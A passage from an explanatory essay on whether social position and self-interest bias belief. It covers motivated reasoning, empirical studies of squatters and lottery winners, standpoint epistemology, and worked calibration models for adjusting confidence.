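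Convenient beliefs are suspicious because people engage in *motivated reasoning*, in which a desire to reach a certain conclusion biases how they gather or assess evidence. Connor, for example, can read more libertarians than critics of libertarianism, give too much weight to a study he likes, or overlook a rival explanation of its results. People can rarely believe something just by wanting to, so he still draws his conclusion from evidence and arguments. That is why it seems to him that his desire played no part.

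Worsnip cites a large body of psychological research showing that people of different politics and levels of education engage in motivated reasoning on many topics. Connor's belief is also exactly the one that motivated reasoning would have produced. He might have reached it by unbiased thinking, but that would be something of a coincidence. It would be a much greater coincidence if the judge had reached her views that way, because her readings of law after law suit her politics.

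The argument has three premises:

1. The convenience of a belief is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. Someone who gets evidence that her belief is irrational should become less confident in it.

Connor should therefore be less confident that income tax is theft. Worsnip does not say by how much, or that Connor must give up the belief. Vavova's principle supports the same conclusion, since Connor can see how well the belief suits him without relying on his view of taxation.

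The first premise is true but sometimes gives very little reason for doubt. It is convenient for a nurse to believe that hospitals need nurses, but almost anyone who looked at the evidence would agree with her. Convenience matters more when reasonable people disagree and their answers match their interests.

Worsnip admits that motivated reasoning does not always make a belief irrational. A person might collect one-sided evidence and then respond to it correctly, or her desires might happen to draw her to the better arguments. But these exceptions feel the same to the person as cases where the belief is irrational, so Connor cannot assume that his case is an exception.

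Critics are most likely to reject the third premise. They hold that Connor's confidence should depend only on how good his arguments are, whatever he learns about his motives. Worsnip replies that Connor can follow this advice only by judging his own arguments, which will seem good to him whether they are or not. If he checks them again, the same desire may bias him again. A critic can answer that advice may be correct even if people follow it badly. Worsnip disagrees because he thinks the right rules for belief depend partly on what happens when imperfect people try to use them.

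The argument also gives Worsnip a reply to White, who thinks that only disagreement matters in these cases. White sees no more reason for doubt when opinions correlate with people's backgrounds or interests than when they are randomly distributed. But if high earners mostly oppose a tax and low earners mostly support it, motivated reasoning may well have affected both groups, because each favors the outcome that would leave it better off.

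### Squatters who became owners

Rich and poor people tend to hold different political views, but that alone does not show that wealth changed anyone's mind, because people who already believe in free markets may work harder to acquire property. To find out whether position affects belief, researchers need cases in which something other than a person's beliefs determined her position.

One such case began in 1981, when about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it had several private owners. The provincial government later passed a law to take over the land and give it to the squatters. Some owners accepted compensation, and the families on their land received legal titles. Other owners went to court, so the families on their land, a short walk away, were left without titles. When the families arrived, none could have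 known which owners would sue.

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, an early draft of their study, compared 313 households that had settled before the owners made their decisions. They also asked 546 residents of greater Buenos Aires the same questions. The table gives the percentage who held each belief.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
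|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible to succeed on your own | 32.2 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| You can trust other people | 29.5 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

In their published article, *The Formation of Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007) report that an index of market-friendly beliefs was 20 percent higher among squatters with land titles than among those without. The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on money and success, and the difference on effort could easily be due to chance.

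The draft also contains null results on values. Families with titles were no more likely to think it fair for a fast bricklayer to earn more than a slower one with a larger family to support. They were also no more likely to think it wrong for a family to occupy land that its owner is not using. If ownership made people adopt whatever principles suited owners, one would expect families with titles to hold these views more often.

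The paper suggests that the titles more likely changed which beliefs were useful to the families than gave them new information. Families with and without titles lived side by side and had similar access to telephones and television. Those with titles had also gained the most from acting as a group, yet they were more likely to say that a person can succeed alone. The paper acknowledges, however, that its design cannot settle how the titles changed beliefs. Some of the change may have come from experience, since a family whose claim the authorities eventually honoured has a little more evidence that people can be trusted than a family still waiting for the courts.

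### Lottery winners

Lotteries offer a similar test for wealth. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, compared Swedes who had won large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. Their 3,362 respondents answered questions between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and the survey instructions did not mention lotteries. Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, real estate and inheritance. The change was about as large as one would expect from the ordinary difference in opinion between richer and poorer Swedes. But the study found no statistically significant effect on views about redistribution, on where people placed themselves between left and right, or on the belief that hard work brings success, though most of the estimates leaned to the right.

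Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) had found much the same in an American study, for which they interviewed 342 lottery winners. Larger prizes made winners more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but had little effect on their broader outlook.

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found a broader change in Britain. They followed the same people through an annual survey, and most of their information came from 541 lottery wins of more than £500. Larger wins were followed by larger shifts towards the Conservatives. Winners were also more sympathetic to the view that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Timing may explain part of the contrast with Sweden, since the British researchers looked at people in the year they won, and the Swedish effects appeared stronger among more recent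 winners.

These results support the step from interests to desires better than the step from desires to biased belief. A winner who turns against inheritance tax may want to keep the money without having changed her mind about what the tax does or whether it is just. The British and Swedish results differ on beliefs about how society works. A prize also gives someone money but not a rich family, a private school education or wealthy friends, so the studies isolate the financial stake and don't show how much the rest of a class position affects what people believe.

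### Group loyalty, wishes and expectations

Researchers can't randomly assign race or gender, so they have to compare existing groups. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) surveyed about 1,500 Americans for *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* and found that white men rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and non-white people of either sex did. This difference, known as the *white male effect*, came largely from about 30 percent of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low and tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than the others.

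Kahan, Braman, Gastil and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that people resist evidence that would threaten their standing in groups they value. On this account, a man whose status depends on industry or gun ownership has a motive to dismiss claims that these are dangerous. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, they found the effect mainly among white men who favoured social hierarchy and individualism. This fits their explanation, but men with those values may also have started with different beliefs about whom to trust on such matters.

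The pattern is not the same everywhere. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception*, found no significant difference between men and women in Sweden, although people of foreign background saw greater risks than native Swedes did. We also cannot tell from such surveys whose ratings were accurate. White men might rate risks lower than everybody else because they underrate dangers, because the others overrate them, or because the groups face different ones.

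It is hard to separate what people want from what they already believe by comparing groups. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated the two before the 2016 US presidential election, when many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to. For them, a poll that favoured Trump was welcome but contradicted their expectations. The researchers analysed answers from 811 people, who said whom they wanted to win and then marked on a sliding scale whom they expected to win. Each person then read a passage about national polls that made a victory for one candidate look likely, and marked the scale again.

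People moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. But they moved less when the polls confirmed what they expected than when the polls contradicted it, mostly because many had been so sure at the start that they could hardly become surer. Among the 370 who had started out less certain, the median shift was 3.1 points on the 100-point scale after welcome polls and 0.7 points after unwelcome ones. Once the researchers set aside people with extreme initial confidence, Trump's and Clinton's supporters showed a similar bias.

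This is the most direct of these tests of whether wishes affect factual beliefs, and the effect is small. The researchers also could not assign the wishes at random, so someone who wanted Trump to win may have had other reasons to distrust a poll that put Clinton ahead.

### From averages to one person's belief

In Buenos Aires, about 67 in every 100 squatters who received titles thought that money is important for happiness, compared with about 49 in every 100 without titles. On the same assumptions as in the unsafe parks example, about 18 of those 67 would not hold the belief without the title, so a squatter with a title who holds it has roughly a one in four chance of holding it because of the title. Even if she does, the title may have changed her mind by giving her new experiences rather than a reason to deceive herself.

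A person's own history can give her much better evidence about whether she is biased than the average for people in her social position does. Suppose a woman thought inheritance tax was fair for twenty years, then changed her mind in the month she learned that her aunt was leaving her a house. She has more reason to suspect bias than a woman whose opinion stayed the same after such news. A belief that goes against someone's financial interests can also be biased, since a rich man who supports higher taxes may enjoy thinking of himself as generous.

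The magistrate had reason to check his view of bail but not to abandon it, which Yarandi calls a "gray case" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. People are bad at finding their own biases by searching their minds. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American. In one of their experiments, participants rated themselves on various qualities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, only about a quarter accepted that their ratings were too favourable. Most said that their ratings were accurate, and some said that they had been too modest.

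Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger one. So when Connor examines his own reasoning and finds only good arguments, he learns very little about whether he is biased, because he would find the same thing if he were. He would do better to take a study that supports his view of taxation and ask whether he would have trusted its methods if it had found the opposite.

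The blind spot also makes accusations of bias an unreliable way to settle disputes. Nathan Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) examines how often people can rationally keep their beliefs by attributing biases to those who disagree with them. A tenant might dismiss a landlord's opinion of rent control because the landlord lives off rents. But the tenant would like a cheaper flat, and if he discounts only the landlord's judgement for self-interest, he will end up more confident than he should be.

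## How a social position can improve judgement

The tenant has a stake in the argument over rent control, but he may also have evidence that the landlord lacks. He may know which repairs the landlord's agent has put off, and where his neighbours went after the last rent increase. Standpoint theorists argue that people with little power sometimes understand how a society works better than powerful people do, partly because of their position in it.

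### From Marx to the "outsider within"

In *Situating Feminist Epistemology*, Ashton and McKenna trace the idea to Georg Lukács's interpretation of Marx. On this interpretation, workers and owners have different perspectives on the same economic exchange. Workers can come to see that the exchange is oppressive, while the owners' position prevents them from seeing this.

Nancy Hartsock applied the argument to gender in 1983. In Marx's version, workers knew what people need to survive because they made those things. Hartsock pointed out that wives and mothers cook, clean and raise children, and cannot leave this work behind at the end of a shift. She thought this gave women more evidence about what human life requires, and a different sense of which questions matter. She cites a Marilyn French novel in which a housewife cleaning a toilet used by three males decides that such work keeps women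 saner than men. Hartsock's argument does not support such a general claim, because a male cleaner may learn what the housewife learns and a woman who employs a cleaner does not.

In *The Science Question in Feminism* (1986), Sandra Harding described standpoint theory as one of three main approaches to feminist epistemology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a standpoint in her sense requires political engagement, whereas anyone can have a perspective. Harding later argued that people long excluded from a science are more likely to notice assumptions that all its insiders share. Patricia Hill Collins (1986) had made a similar argument about Black women in sociology, her own field. These "outsiders within", as she called them, had learned the discipline's theories but were less likely than their colleagues to accept its sexist and racist assumptions, because those assumptions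 were about people like them.

### Four separate claims

These writers made several claims, and a critic can accept some of them while rejecting others. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, and Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, both separate what people gain from a social location from what they gain from a standpoint. This leaves four theses:

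- Situated knowledge: a person's social location affects what she experiences, and so what she is likely to know.
- Epistemic advantage: a marginalised social location, meaning one with little power, can make people more likely to answer certain questions correctly.
- Epistemic privilege: a marginalised standpoint gives a less distorted understanding of some part of social life than a dominant standpoint does.
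- Achievement: nobody has a standpoint just by belonging to a group. People have to work for one, usually together, by examining how power shapes what they and others believe.

The first thesis is hard to deny. Milanovich points out that people who work overnight learn things about a city that daytime workers don't. But different knowledge is not necessarily better, and rich families also know more than most about some things, such as trusts and private schools. Defenders of the epistemic advantage thesis therefore have to argue that having little power helps people answer a particular question. Ashton and McKenna note that standpoint theorists usually make this argument one subject at a time, and that it is easiest to make about social relations.

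Toole's Vertical Campus case, about Elsabeth and Janie, shows that someone can have an advantage in judgement without being socially privileged. Because Elsabeth has to wait for the lift and for someone to open the doors, she can suggest specific changes in the accessibility survey.

Milanovich argues that Elsabeth has an epistemic advantage here but that nothing in the story suggests she has achieved a standpoint. She knows about the doors because she has to get through them. To achieve a standpoint, she would have to investigate with other people why the college accepts such a building and how living with such buildings has affected her own expectations. She might then ask for Braille labels in the lift, though she does not need them herself. She might also conclude that the shame she feels about needing help comes from her society's attitudes to disability. Other people could learn from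 her location too, since an assistant who went everywhere with her would soon know much of what she knows about the building.

### Ways in which a position could help

Experience can supply evidence. Elsabeth's waits are much more likely if the building is inaccessible than if it is accessible. Janie's easy journeys give her almost no evidence about access, because she would have walked through the doors without trouble in either case. She would be wrong to treat "I have never noticed a problem" as evidence that there isn't one.

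People also need concepts to recognise what their evidence shows. In the 1970s, women developed the concept of sexual harassment to describe how male colleagues and superiors treated them at work. Toole gives the example of colourism, or prejudice in favour of lighter skin. If two people look at the same magazine covers, the one with this concept is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on them more often than dark-skinned ones. People tend to develop concepts for their own experiences, so they often have these concepts before others do. This advantage shrinks as a concept spreads, and most men now know what sexual harassment is.

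Ashton and McKenna describe a scientific question that later research settled. Researchers knew that sexual activity among rhesus monkeys peaked when the females were ovulating. The females were initiating it, but researchers assumed the opposite and tried to explain how the males knew when to start. Scientists had recorded females initiating sex more than thirty years before 1976, when one of the men who dominated the field published a paper distinguishing a female's active solicitation from mere receptivity. Kim Wallen, who studies hormones and behaviour, attributes the shift to the women's movement, the growing number of female graduate students, or both. Since a man wrote the crucial paper, the example may be better evidence for the value of feminist criticism than for the value of being a woman.

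Ashton and McKenna also use the monkey example to argue that social values help determine what counts as evidence. A more cautious interpretation is that the females' behaviour was already evidence, but researchers failed to recognise it because of sexist assumptions. This interpretation is enough to support the epistemic advantage thesis.

Position can also affect what people notice and which explanations occur to them. Quill Kukla uses the term "second nature" for a habit of noticing that comes from training or long experience. In *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology*, Toole imagines two teaching assistants, Jack and Jane, whose logic class is mostly male. Both have heard a rumour that the lecturer behaves inappropriately with female students, and both know that some people think women are less interested in logic. Jack supposes that women aren't interested. Jane, who is more likely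 to have had to avoid a harasser when choosing classes, suspects that the rumour kept them away. Jane may be wrong, but she has thought of an explanation that can now be checked.

A social position can also improve judgement through motivation, since people who suffer from a practice usually have more reason to understand it than people who don't. They need not want to reach a particular conclusion. A servant who wants to know whether her employer is in a dangerous mood, for example, gains nothing from a comforting mistake. But a strong motive to avoid one kind of error can increase another. Suppose a woman walking home at night is unsure whether the man behind her is following her. Missing a real threat would be far worse than making a needless detour, so she might sensibly cross the road on weak evidence. If she also *believes* she is being followed whenever the evidence is that weak, she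 will miss fewer threats but have more false beliefs about harmless men.

Finally, people with little power often have to understand the dominant view as well as their own. W. E. B. Du Bois called this "double consciousness". An employee has to predict how her manager will see things, but the manager can often ignore her view. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, gives the example of Blanche, a Black maid in a novel by Barbara Neely. The white family she works for does not fully recognise her as someone who knows things, but she listens to them as she works and eventually solves a series of murders. Her position also has limits, since a family may talk freely in front of a maid but still keep its bank statements from her.

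### Toole's comparison with experts

Toole explains epistemic advantage with the restaurant bill example that philosophers use to explain peerhood. If a peer is someone as likely as you to be right, someone with an advantage is more likely than you to be right. Toole proposes that someone has this advantage when they have more relevant evidence or are more competent at handling it. If your friend has drunk too much wine to do the sum, you have the advantage because you are more competent. If she is sober but guesses the total without looking at the bill, you have it because you have more evidence.

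The "or" in Toole's definition causes a problem. Suppose you have read the bill but are drunk, while your friend is sober but has not seen it. By the definition, each of you has an advantage over the other, but at most one of you can be more likely to be right. The definition works if the person who is better in one respect is no worse in the other. Otherwise, we have to compare their overall reliability. This matters for social location because a person's position might give her more evidence but also a desire that distorts how she uses it.

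Toole also does not mention oppression in her definition. An architect who has tested hundreds of buildings with wheelchair users might know more than Elsabeth about accessible design, though less about the doors on her floor. Toole holds that marginalisation may be necessary for *some* advantages, such as having certain experiences first-hand, but she accepts that other people can get evidence of oppression through testimony and observation.

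Epistemic privilege requires more, and Toole compares achieving it to training as a doctor or a mechanic. In *consciousness-raising*, people meet in groups, look for common patterns in their experiences and ask what social arrangements explain them. A woman who blamed herself for her boss's behaviour may discover that several others have had the same trouble. Toole argues that consciousness-raising, like professional training, gives people concepts that help them gather evidence and makes them better at drawing conclusions from it. Someone might know the term "sexual harassment" and still mistake a case of it for harmless flirting because she has never practised applying the term.

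She concludes that belonging to a marginalised group is neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic privilege. A woman who has never examined sexism lacks a feminist standpoint, and a man can gain one by examining it. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, agrees that white women and men can achieve Black feminist standpoints, and thinks that denying this gives them an excuse to stay ignorant and silent.

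The comparison with medicine is less convincing when it comes to how people discover their mistakes. A doctor may find out she is wrong when her patients get worse or other doctors test her methods. Members of a consciousness-raising group might treat a pattern in their own experiences as typical of everyone in their position, especially if people with different experiences stay away. Toole admits it is difficult to say who has achieved a standpoint. One clear example she offers is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists who in 1977 criticised both white-led feminism and male-dominated Black nationalism. But explaining how such groups *can* gain insight does not show that a particular group has.

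### Contingent advantage and false consciousness

Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they tend to have more experience of it and stronger motives to understand it. On Dror's view this advantage is contingent, since an outsider who learned enough about those experiences, and who cared enough, could know as much. The main exception is knowledge that depends on what the oppression feels like. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people also have an *affective* advantage, one that involves emotions. Even if some knowledge requires having felt the oppression, an outsider can still find out how many employers discriminate.

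Being oppressed can also make oppression harder to recognise. Dror (2021), in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation*, holds that ideology can distort how oppressed people see their own situation, even if they also have advantages over everyone else. Marxists call this *false consciousness*. Suppose a woman in the 1950s believes that women have no head for business. She has never seen a woman run a company, which seems to support her belief. But she has never seen one because banks refuse to lend to women and firms refuse to promote them, so her social position has given her misleading evidence.

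The achievement thesis deals with this problem by requiring people to examine such beliefs. Milanovich complains that Dror plays down the thesis by treating the benefits of a standpoint as much the same as those of a location. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, by contrast, suspects that educated people will decide in advance what counts as achievement and then recognise a standpoint only in those who agree with them. He proposes that a group's standpoint is whatever view would win a majority vote among its affected members.

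Bright supports his proposal with Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes how reliable a majority is when people vote independently. If each of 101 people has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if false consciousness reduces each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Even in the first case, a shared source of misinformation would make the votes less independent and the majority less trustworthy. The theorem therefore supports his proposal only if members of the group already tend to be right on the question. Milanovich similarly objects that a majority view may reflect ideology, and argues that a standpoint should help people discover where that view came from.

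### An advantage that comes from listening

Wu describes a mechanism that depends on who listens to whom, not on what oppression is like. In Wu's computer model, the members of a community try to find out which of two options works better, such as an old drug and a new one. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. In one version, the new drug works 60 percent of the time, but the members know only that the rate is either 60 or 40 percent.

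Each member starts with a random credence that the new drug is better. In every round, she tests the new drug if her credence is above 0.5, and otherwise uses the old one. She then updates her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If her credence is 0.7 and she sees the new drug work once, her new credence is

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

She learns nothing about the new drug from results for the old one. If every member's credence falls to 0.5 or below, they all stop testing the new drug and never discover their mistake.

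Wu divides this community into two groups. Marginalised members learn from everyone's results, but dominant members ignore those from the marginalised group. Wu cites evidence that people do listen in this one-sided way. In Meera Deo's study of American law professors, for example, one woman had counted more than ten occasions when her colleagues ignored something she said until a man repeated it.

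Wu ran the model 10,000 times at each combination of settings. The marginalised group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group, partly because its members had more information. They also found the truth more often than members of a community in which everyone listened to everyone, except in some cases where learning was very quick. They did better because a good drug can do badly in its first few trials by chance, and when everyone hears about the failures, everyone may abandon the drug at once. When dominant members hear only some of the results, they change their minds more slowly and may keep testing the drug, and the marginalised group can learn from those later trials. The community as a whole did worse than it would have if everyone had listened to everyone.

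In another version, dominant members discount the marginalised group's results instead of ignoring them. With a discount of one half, a dominant member who starts at 0.7 and hears of one success moves to about 0.74 instead of 0.78. Both groups then reach the same answer, but the marginalised group usually gets there first. Wu also tried networks in which people mostly talk to members of their own group. Marginalised members still found the truth more often, even when they had fewer contacts than dominant members, but they were no longer faster.

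The model assumes that both groups face the same question, that everyone reasons correctly from the results they accept, and that marginalised people have some access to the dominant group's results. If the dominant group ignores marginalised people's results and also withholds its own, the two groups learn separately, and a small marginalised group may do worse. If the dominant group withholds its own results but uses everyone else's, it gains the advantage instead. Wu notes that companies can gain in this way when their scientists read academic research but do not publish their own. Wu and Zollman, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how hard it is to know when such a model applies to a real social system.

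### Tests of accuracy

Wu's results come from simulations, so they do not show which real groups are more accurate. Testing that requires questions with known answers. Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, asked Black and white American students whether various statements about past racism were true. Some statements described real events and others were invented, so a student could not get a good score by believing every report of racism. The Black students were better at telling the real events from the invented ones. They also perceived more racism in the present, and the difference in historical knowledge statistically explained part of the gap in perceived racism.

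The Black students in this comparison attended historically Black universities and the white students attended a different university, so what they were taught there may explain some of the difference. Later studies have had mixed results. Bonam and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, reported that white Americans perceived more racism after learning about the government's role in creating Black ghettos. Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2019), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, found weaker support for the hypothesis. If teaching can change what white people perceive, as Bonam's result suggests, Toole and Dror are right that outsiders can acquire at least some of the advantage.

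Kraus, Rucker and Richeson (2017), in *Americans Misperceive Racial Economic Equality*, compared people's estimates of economic equality between Black and white Americans with national statistics. Their 1,377 participants were Black and white people with high or low incomes. On average, participants overestimated current equality by about 25 percent, and Black participants made this error too. People who believed more strongly that the world is just tended to overestimate more, as we would expect if false consciousness were part of the explanation. When judging the past, high-income white participants tended to overestimate equality, while Black participants tended to underestimate it.

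Researchers can compare opinions about hiring discrimination with field experiments, in which they send employers similar applications from fictitious candidates of different races. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring over Time* (Quillian et al., 2017) found that white applicants in the United States received on average 36 percent more responses than equally qualified Black applicants. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of Black adults but only 22 percent of white adults said that Black people were treated less fairly than white people at work. The experiments support the answer most Black respondents gave, at least for hiring.

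But the survey did not measure how much discrimination respondents thought there was, so someone who greatly exaggerated it would still count as correct. Haaland and Roth (2023), in *Beliefs about Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*, asked Americans to estimate its extent in hiring. They found wide disagreement, especially between Democrats and Republicans. A person's politics may therefore predict some of her errors about discrimination better than her race does.

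### What an advantage means for credence

An advantage gives someone a reason for confidence only on questions it helps her answer. Using a wheelchair helps Elsabeth judge the doors, but it gives her no special insight into whether people with poor sight can read the signs. A cleaner may know which managers shout at their staff without knowing whether the company is about to go bankrupt. A further difficulty is that people may be unable to agree on who has the advantage without first agreeing on the answer.

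People within a group also vary a great deal around its average. Suppose two groups take a history test, their scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and their averages differ by half a standard deviation, a fairly large difference by the standards of psychology. A random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other only about 64 percent of the time. Someone who has read widely on the subject, or knows that she hasn't, has better evidence of her own accuracy than her group's average provides.

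A person's group can be informative when we know nothing else about her. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a discussion of when to seek evidence from oppressed people, notes that social location can serve as a proxy for sources of advantage that we cannot observe. This is why the administrator who had read only Elsabeth's verdict had reason to trust it more on learning that she uses a wheelchair. But if Elsabeth has already taken every wait at the doors into account, she should not raise her credence again because she is a wheelchair user, since that would count the same evidence twice. Her position gives her a further reason for confidence only if it has also made her better at interpreting what she sees, or if she has forgotten the individual waits and is relying on a general impression they left.

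Toole's earlier paper makes a related point about people who have the same evidence. She imagines two Oklahoma City residents, Moira, who is Black, and June, who is white. They watch the same news report about Daniel Holtzclaw, a white police officer accused of sexually assaulting at least thirteen women, nearly all of them Black. According to the report, many of the women delayed coming forward, and the reporter doubts their claims because of their criminal backgrounds. June thinks they could be lying. Moira believes them, and thinks they waited because they expected nobody to believe poor Black women who accused a policeman. In 2015, a jury convicted Holtzclaw of assaulting several of the women.

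Toole stipulates that Moira and June have the same relevant background beliefs, so she holds that they should be equally confident. On her view, their social locations explain why Moira responds well to the evidence and June does not, but do not make different credences rational. If June learned this about herself, she would have evidence of error and a reason to move towards Moira's view. In real life, Moira might also know more than June about how the police treat Black women. They would then have different evidence, and June's lower credence could be reasonable until she heard what Moira knew.

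## How far confidence should move: a worked model

June has a reason to move towards Moira's view of the Holtzclaw case, but how far should she move? One answer treats a person's mind as an instrument. If a thermometer is right four days out of five, its user should have a credence of about 0.8 in today's reading, even without knowing how it works. Roger White asks in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) whether people should treat their own beliefs the same way.

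He considers the Calibration Rule but stops short of defending it. Under this rule, someone who concludes that a claim is true should give it a credence equal to her *prior expected reliability*, the chance she would have given herself of getting such a question right before she worked through it. Using a prior estimate builds in the independence that Vavova's principle also requires. The reliability is "expected" because she may be unsure how reliable she is. If she thinks she is equally likely to get 90 percent or 60 percent of such questions right, her expected reliability is 75 percent.

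Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, apply the rule to Anton, an anaesthetist choosing between dose A and dose B. He studies the medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. Then the hospital's chef confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who eat them choose the right dose only 60 percent of the time. The mushrooms were in fact ordinary porcini, but Anton has no reason to suspect this, so his credence in B should be 0.6. Race, gender or class would enter the calculation as the mushrooms do, as a fact about the judge that changes how often she should expect to be right.

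Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing*, starts from the confidence a person already has. Suppose you saw a murder and are 0.95 confident that John did it. You then learn that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, and that those who are 95 percent sure are right only 70 percent of the time. (The 70 percent is illustrative, as are all the figures in the examples below.) Roush's rule is

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z,

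where P is your credence and PR is objective probability. In words, if your credence in a claim is n, and you think such claims have a probability of z when you are that confident, your credence should be z. So you should now be 0.70 confident that John did it.

Under this rule, the same fact about a group can lower one member's confidence and raise another's. Someone who learns that people like her are right 80 percent of the time should become less confident if she was 95 percent sure and more confident if she was 70 percent sure.

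### Group membership and experience

Suppose people predict whether a housing office will approve each family's claim for a benefit. The office approves half of all claims. People who grew up poor (group A) predict its decisions correctly 80 percent of the time, and people who grew up comfortably off (group B) do so 60 percent of the time. Each group is equally accurate for claims that are approved and claims that are refused. If all someone knows about her own reliability is which group she belongs to, her credence in her prediction should be 0.80 if she is in A and 0.60 if she is in B.

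Now suppose the real difference is whether a person has ever applied for the benefit herself. People who have applied are right 85 percent of the time and people who haven't are right 55 percent of the time, whichever group they belong to. Five-sixths of group A have applied, but only one-sixth of group B. This accounts for both averages:

A: 5/6 × 0.85 + 1/6 × 0.55 = 0.80

B: 1/6 × 0.85 + 5/6 × 0.55 = 0.60

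Once a woman takes into account whether she has applied, her group should not change her credence any further. If she has applied, her credence should be 0.85, even if she grew up rich. If she grew up poor but never applied, it should be 0.55, which is lower than the average for group B. Philosophers and statisticians say that the experience *screens off* the group.

*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* applies this kind of reasoning to the question of whom to ask about oppression. Of two members of a racial minority, one may have suffered discrimination while the other has avoided it, perhaps because she grew up extremely rich or has just arrived from a country where her race was no disadvantage. Someone who knows only their race has no reason to prefer either as a source of evidence, but after learning their histories should ask the one who has suffered discrimination.

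The post holds that information about experience supersedes social location "greatly (but not completely)", because group membership can still indicate things nobody has observed. In the housing example, applicants who grew up poor might also hear how their neighbours' claims turned out. Suppose this makes them right 87 percent of the time, and applicants from comfortable homes 80 percent. Group membership would still matter after we knew who had applied, but the gap would be 7 points instead of 20. It might disappear if we also asked people about their neighbours.

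The remark "you only think the claim will fail because you grew up comfortably off" is therefore a reasonable challenge to someone who has nothing else to go on, but a poor one to someone who has filled in the form.

### People who belong to several groups

The housing example has only two groups, but a real person belongs to many, and their success rates may differ. The *reference class problem* is that it is unclear which group's rate should set her credence.

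Combining the averages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a working-class woman learns that women answer a certain question correctly 70 percent of the time and men 60 percent. She also learns that working-class people are right 70 percent of the time and middle-class people 60 percent. She can't infer that she should be more than 70 percent confident, even though she belongs to the more accurate group on both counts. If the four combinations of gender and class are equally common, both columns of this table fit everything she has learned.

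| Percentage who answer correctly | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Working-class women | 60 | 90 |
| Middle-class women | 80 | 50 |
| Working-class men | 80 | 50 |
| Middle-class men | 40 | 70 |

In the first case she should be less confident than a woman who knows only the average for women, and in the second far more confident. She could learn which case she is in only from a study of working-class women.

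Roush advises using the most specific class that you have reason to think is relevant and for which you have data. The second condition is often the harder one to meet. If nine of the twelve working-class women in a survey answered correctly, their score was 75 percent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. It would then be sensible to give some weight to the larger groups as well, though there is no universally accepted formula for how much.

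Roush also uses the shortage of data to answer the worry that self-doubt, once it starts, never stops. The witness who has lowered their confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 could ask how reliable witnesses are after making that correction, and then ask the same about any further correction. But each question concerns a narrower class of people than the one before, and Roush suspects that the data typically run out after the first step. Chronic second-guessers think they are asking the same question again, so they don't notice that they have run out of evidence.

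### Judges with a stake in the answer

In the housing example, each person was equally reliable whichever answer she gave. This changes when a directional desire pushes someone towards one answer. Suppose a city is considering a rent cap, and the disputed claim, *p*, is that the cap will cause owners to take flats off the rental market. Landlords who oppose the cap would like *p* to be true. Before anyone looks at the evidence, *p* is as likely to be true as false.

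A neutral judge believes claims like *p* in 70 percent of the cases where they are true and in 30 percent of the cases where they are false. Because the odds were even to begin with, we can find the right credence by dividing the first figure by the sum of the two:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70.

A landlord believes such claims in 90 percent of the cases where they are true, but also in 60 percent of the cases where they are false. He rarely misses a true claim that suits him, because he accepts most claims that suit him. When he finds himself believing *p*, his credence should be

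0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60.

Accounting for his bias lowers his confidence by ten points, but his belief is still some evidence for *p*, because he is more likely to hold it when *p* is true.

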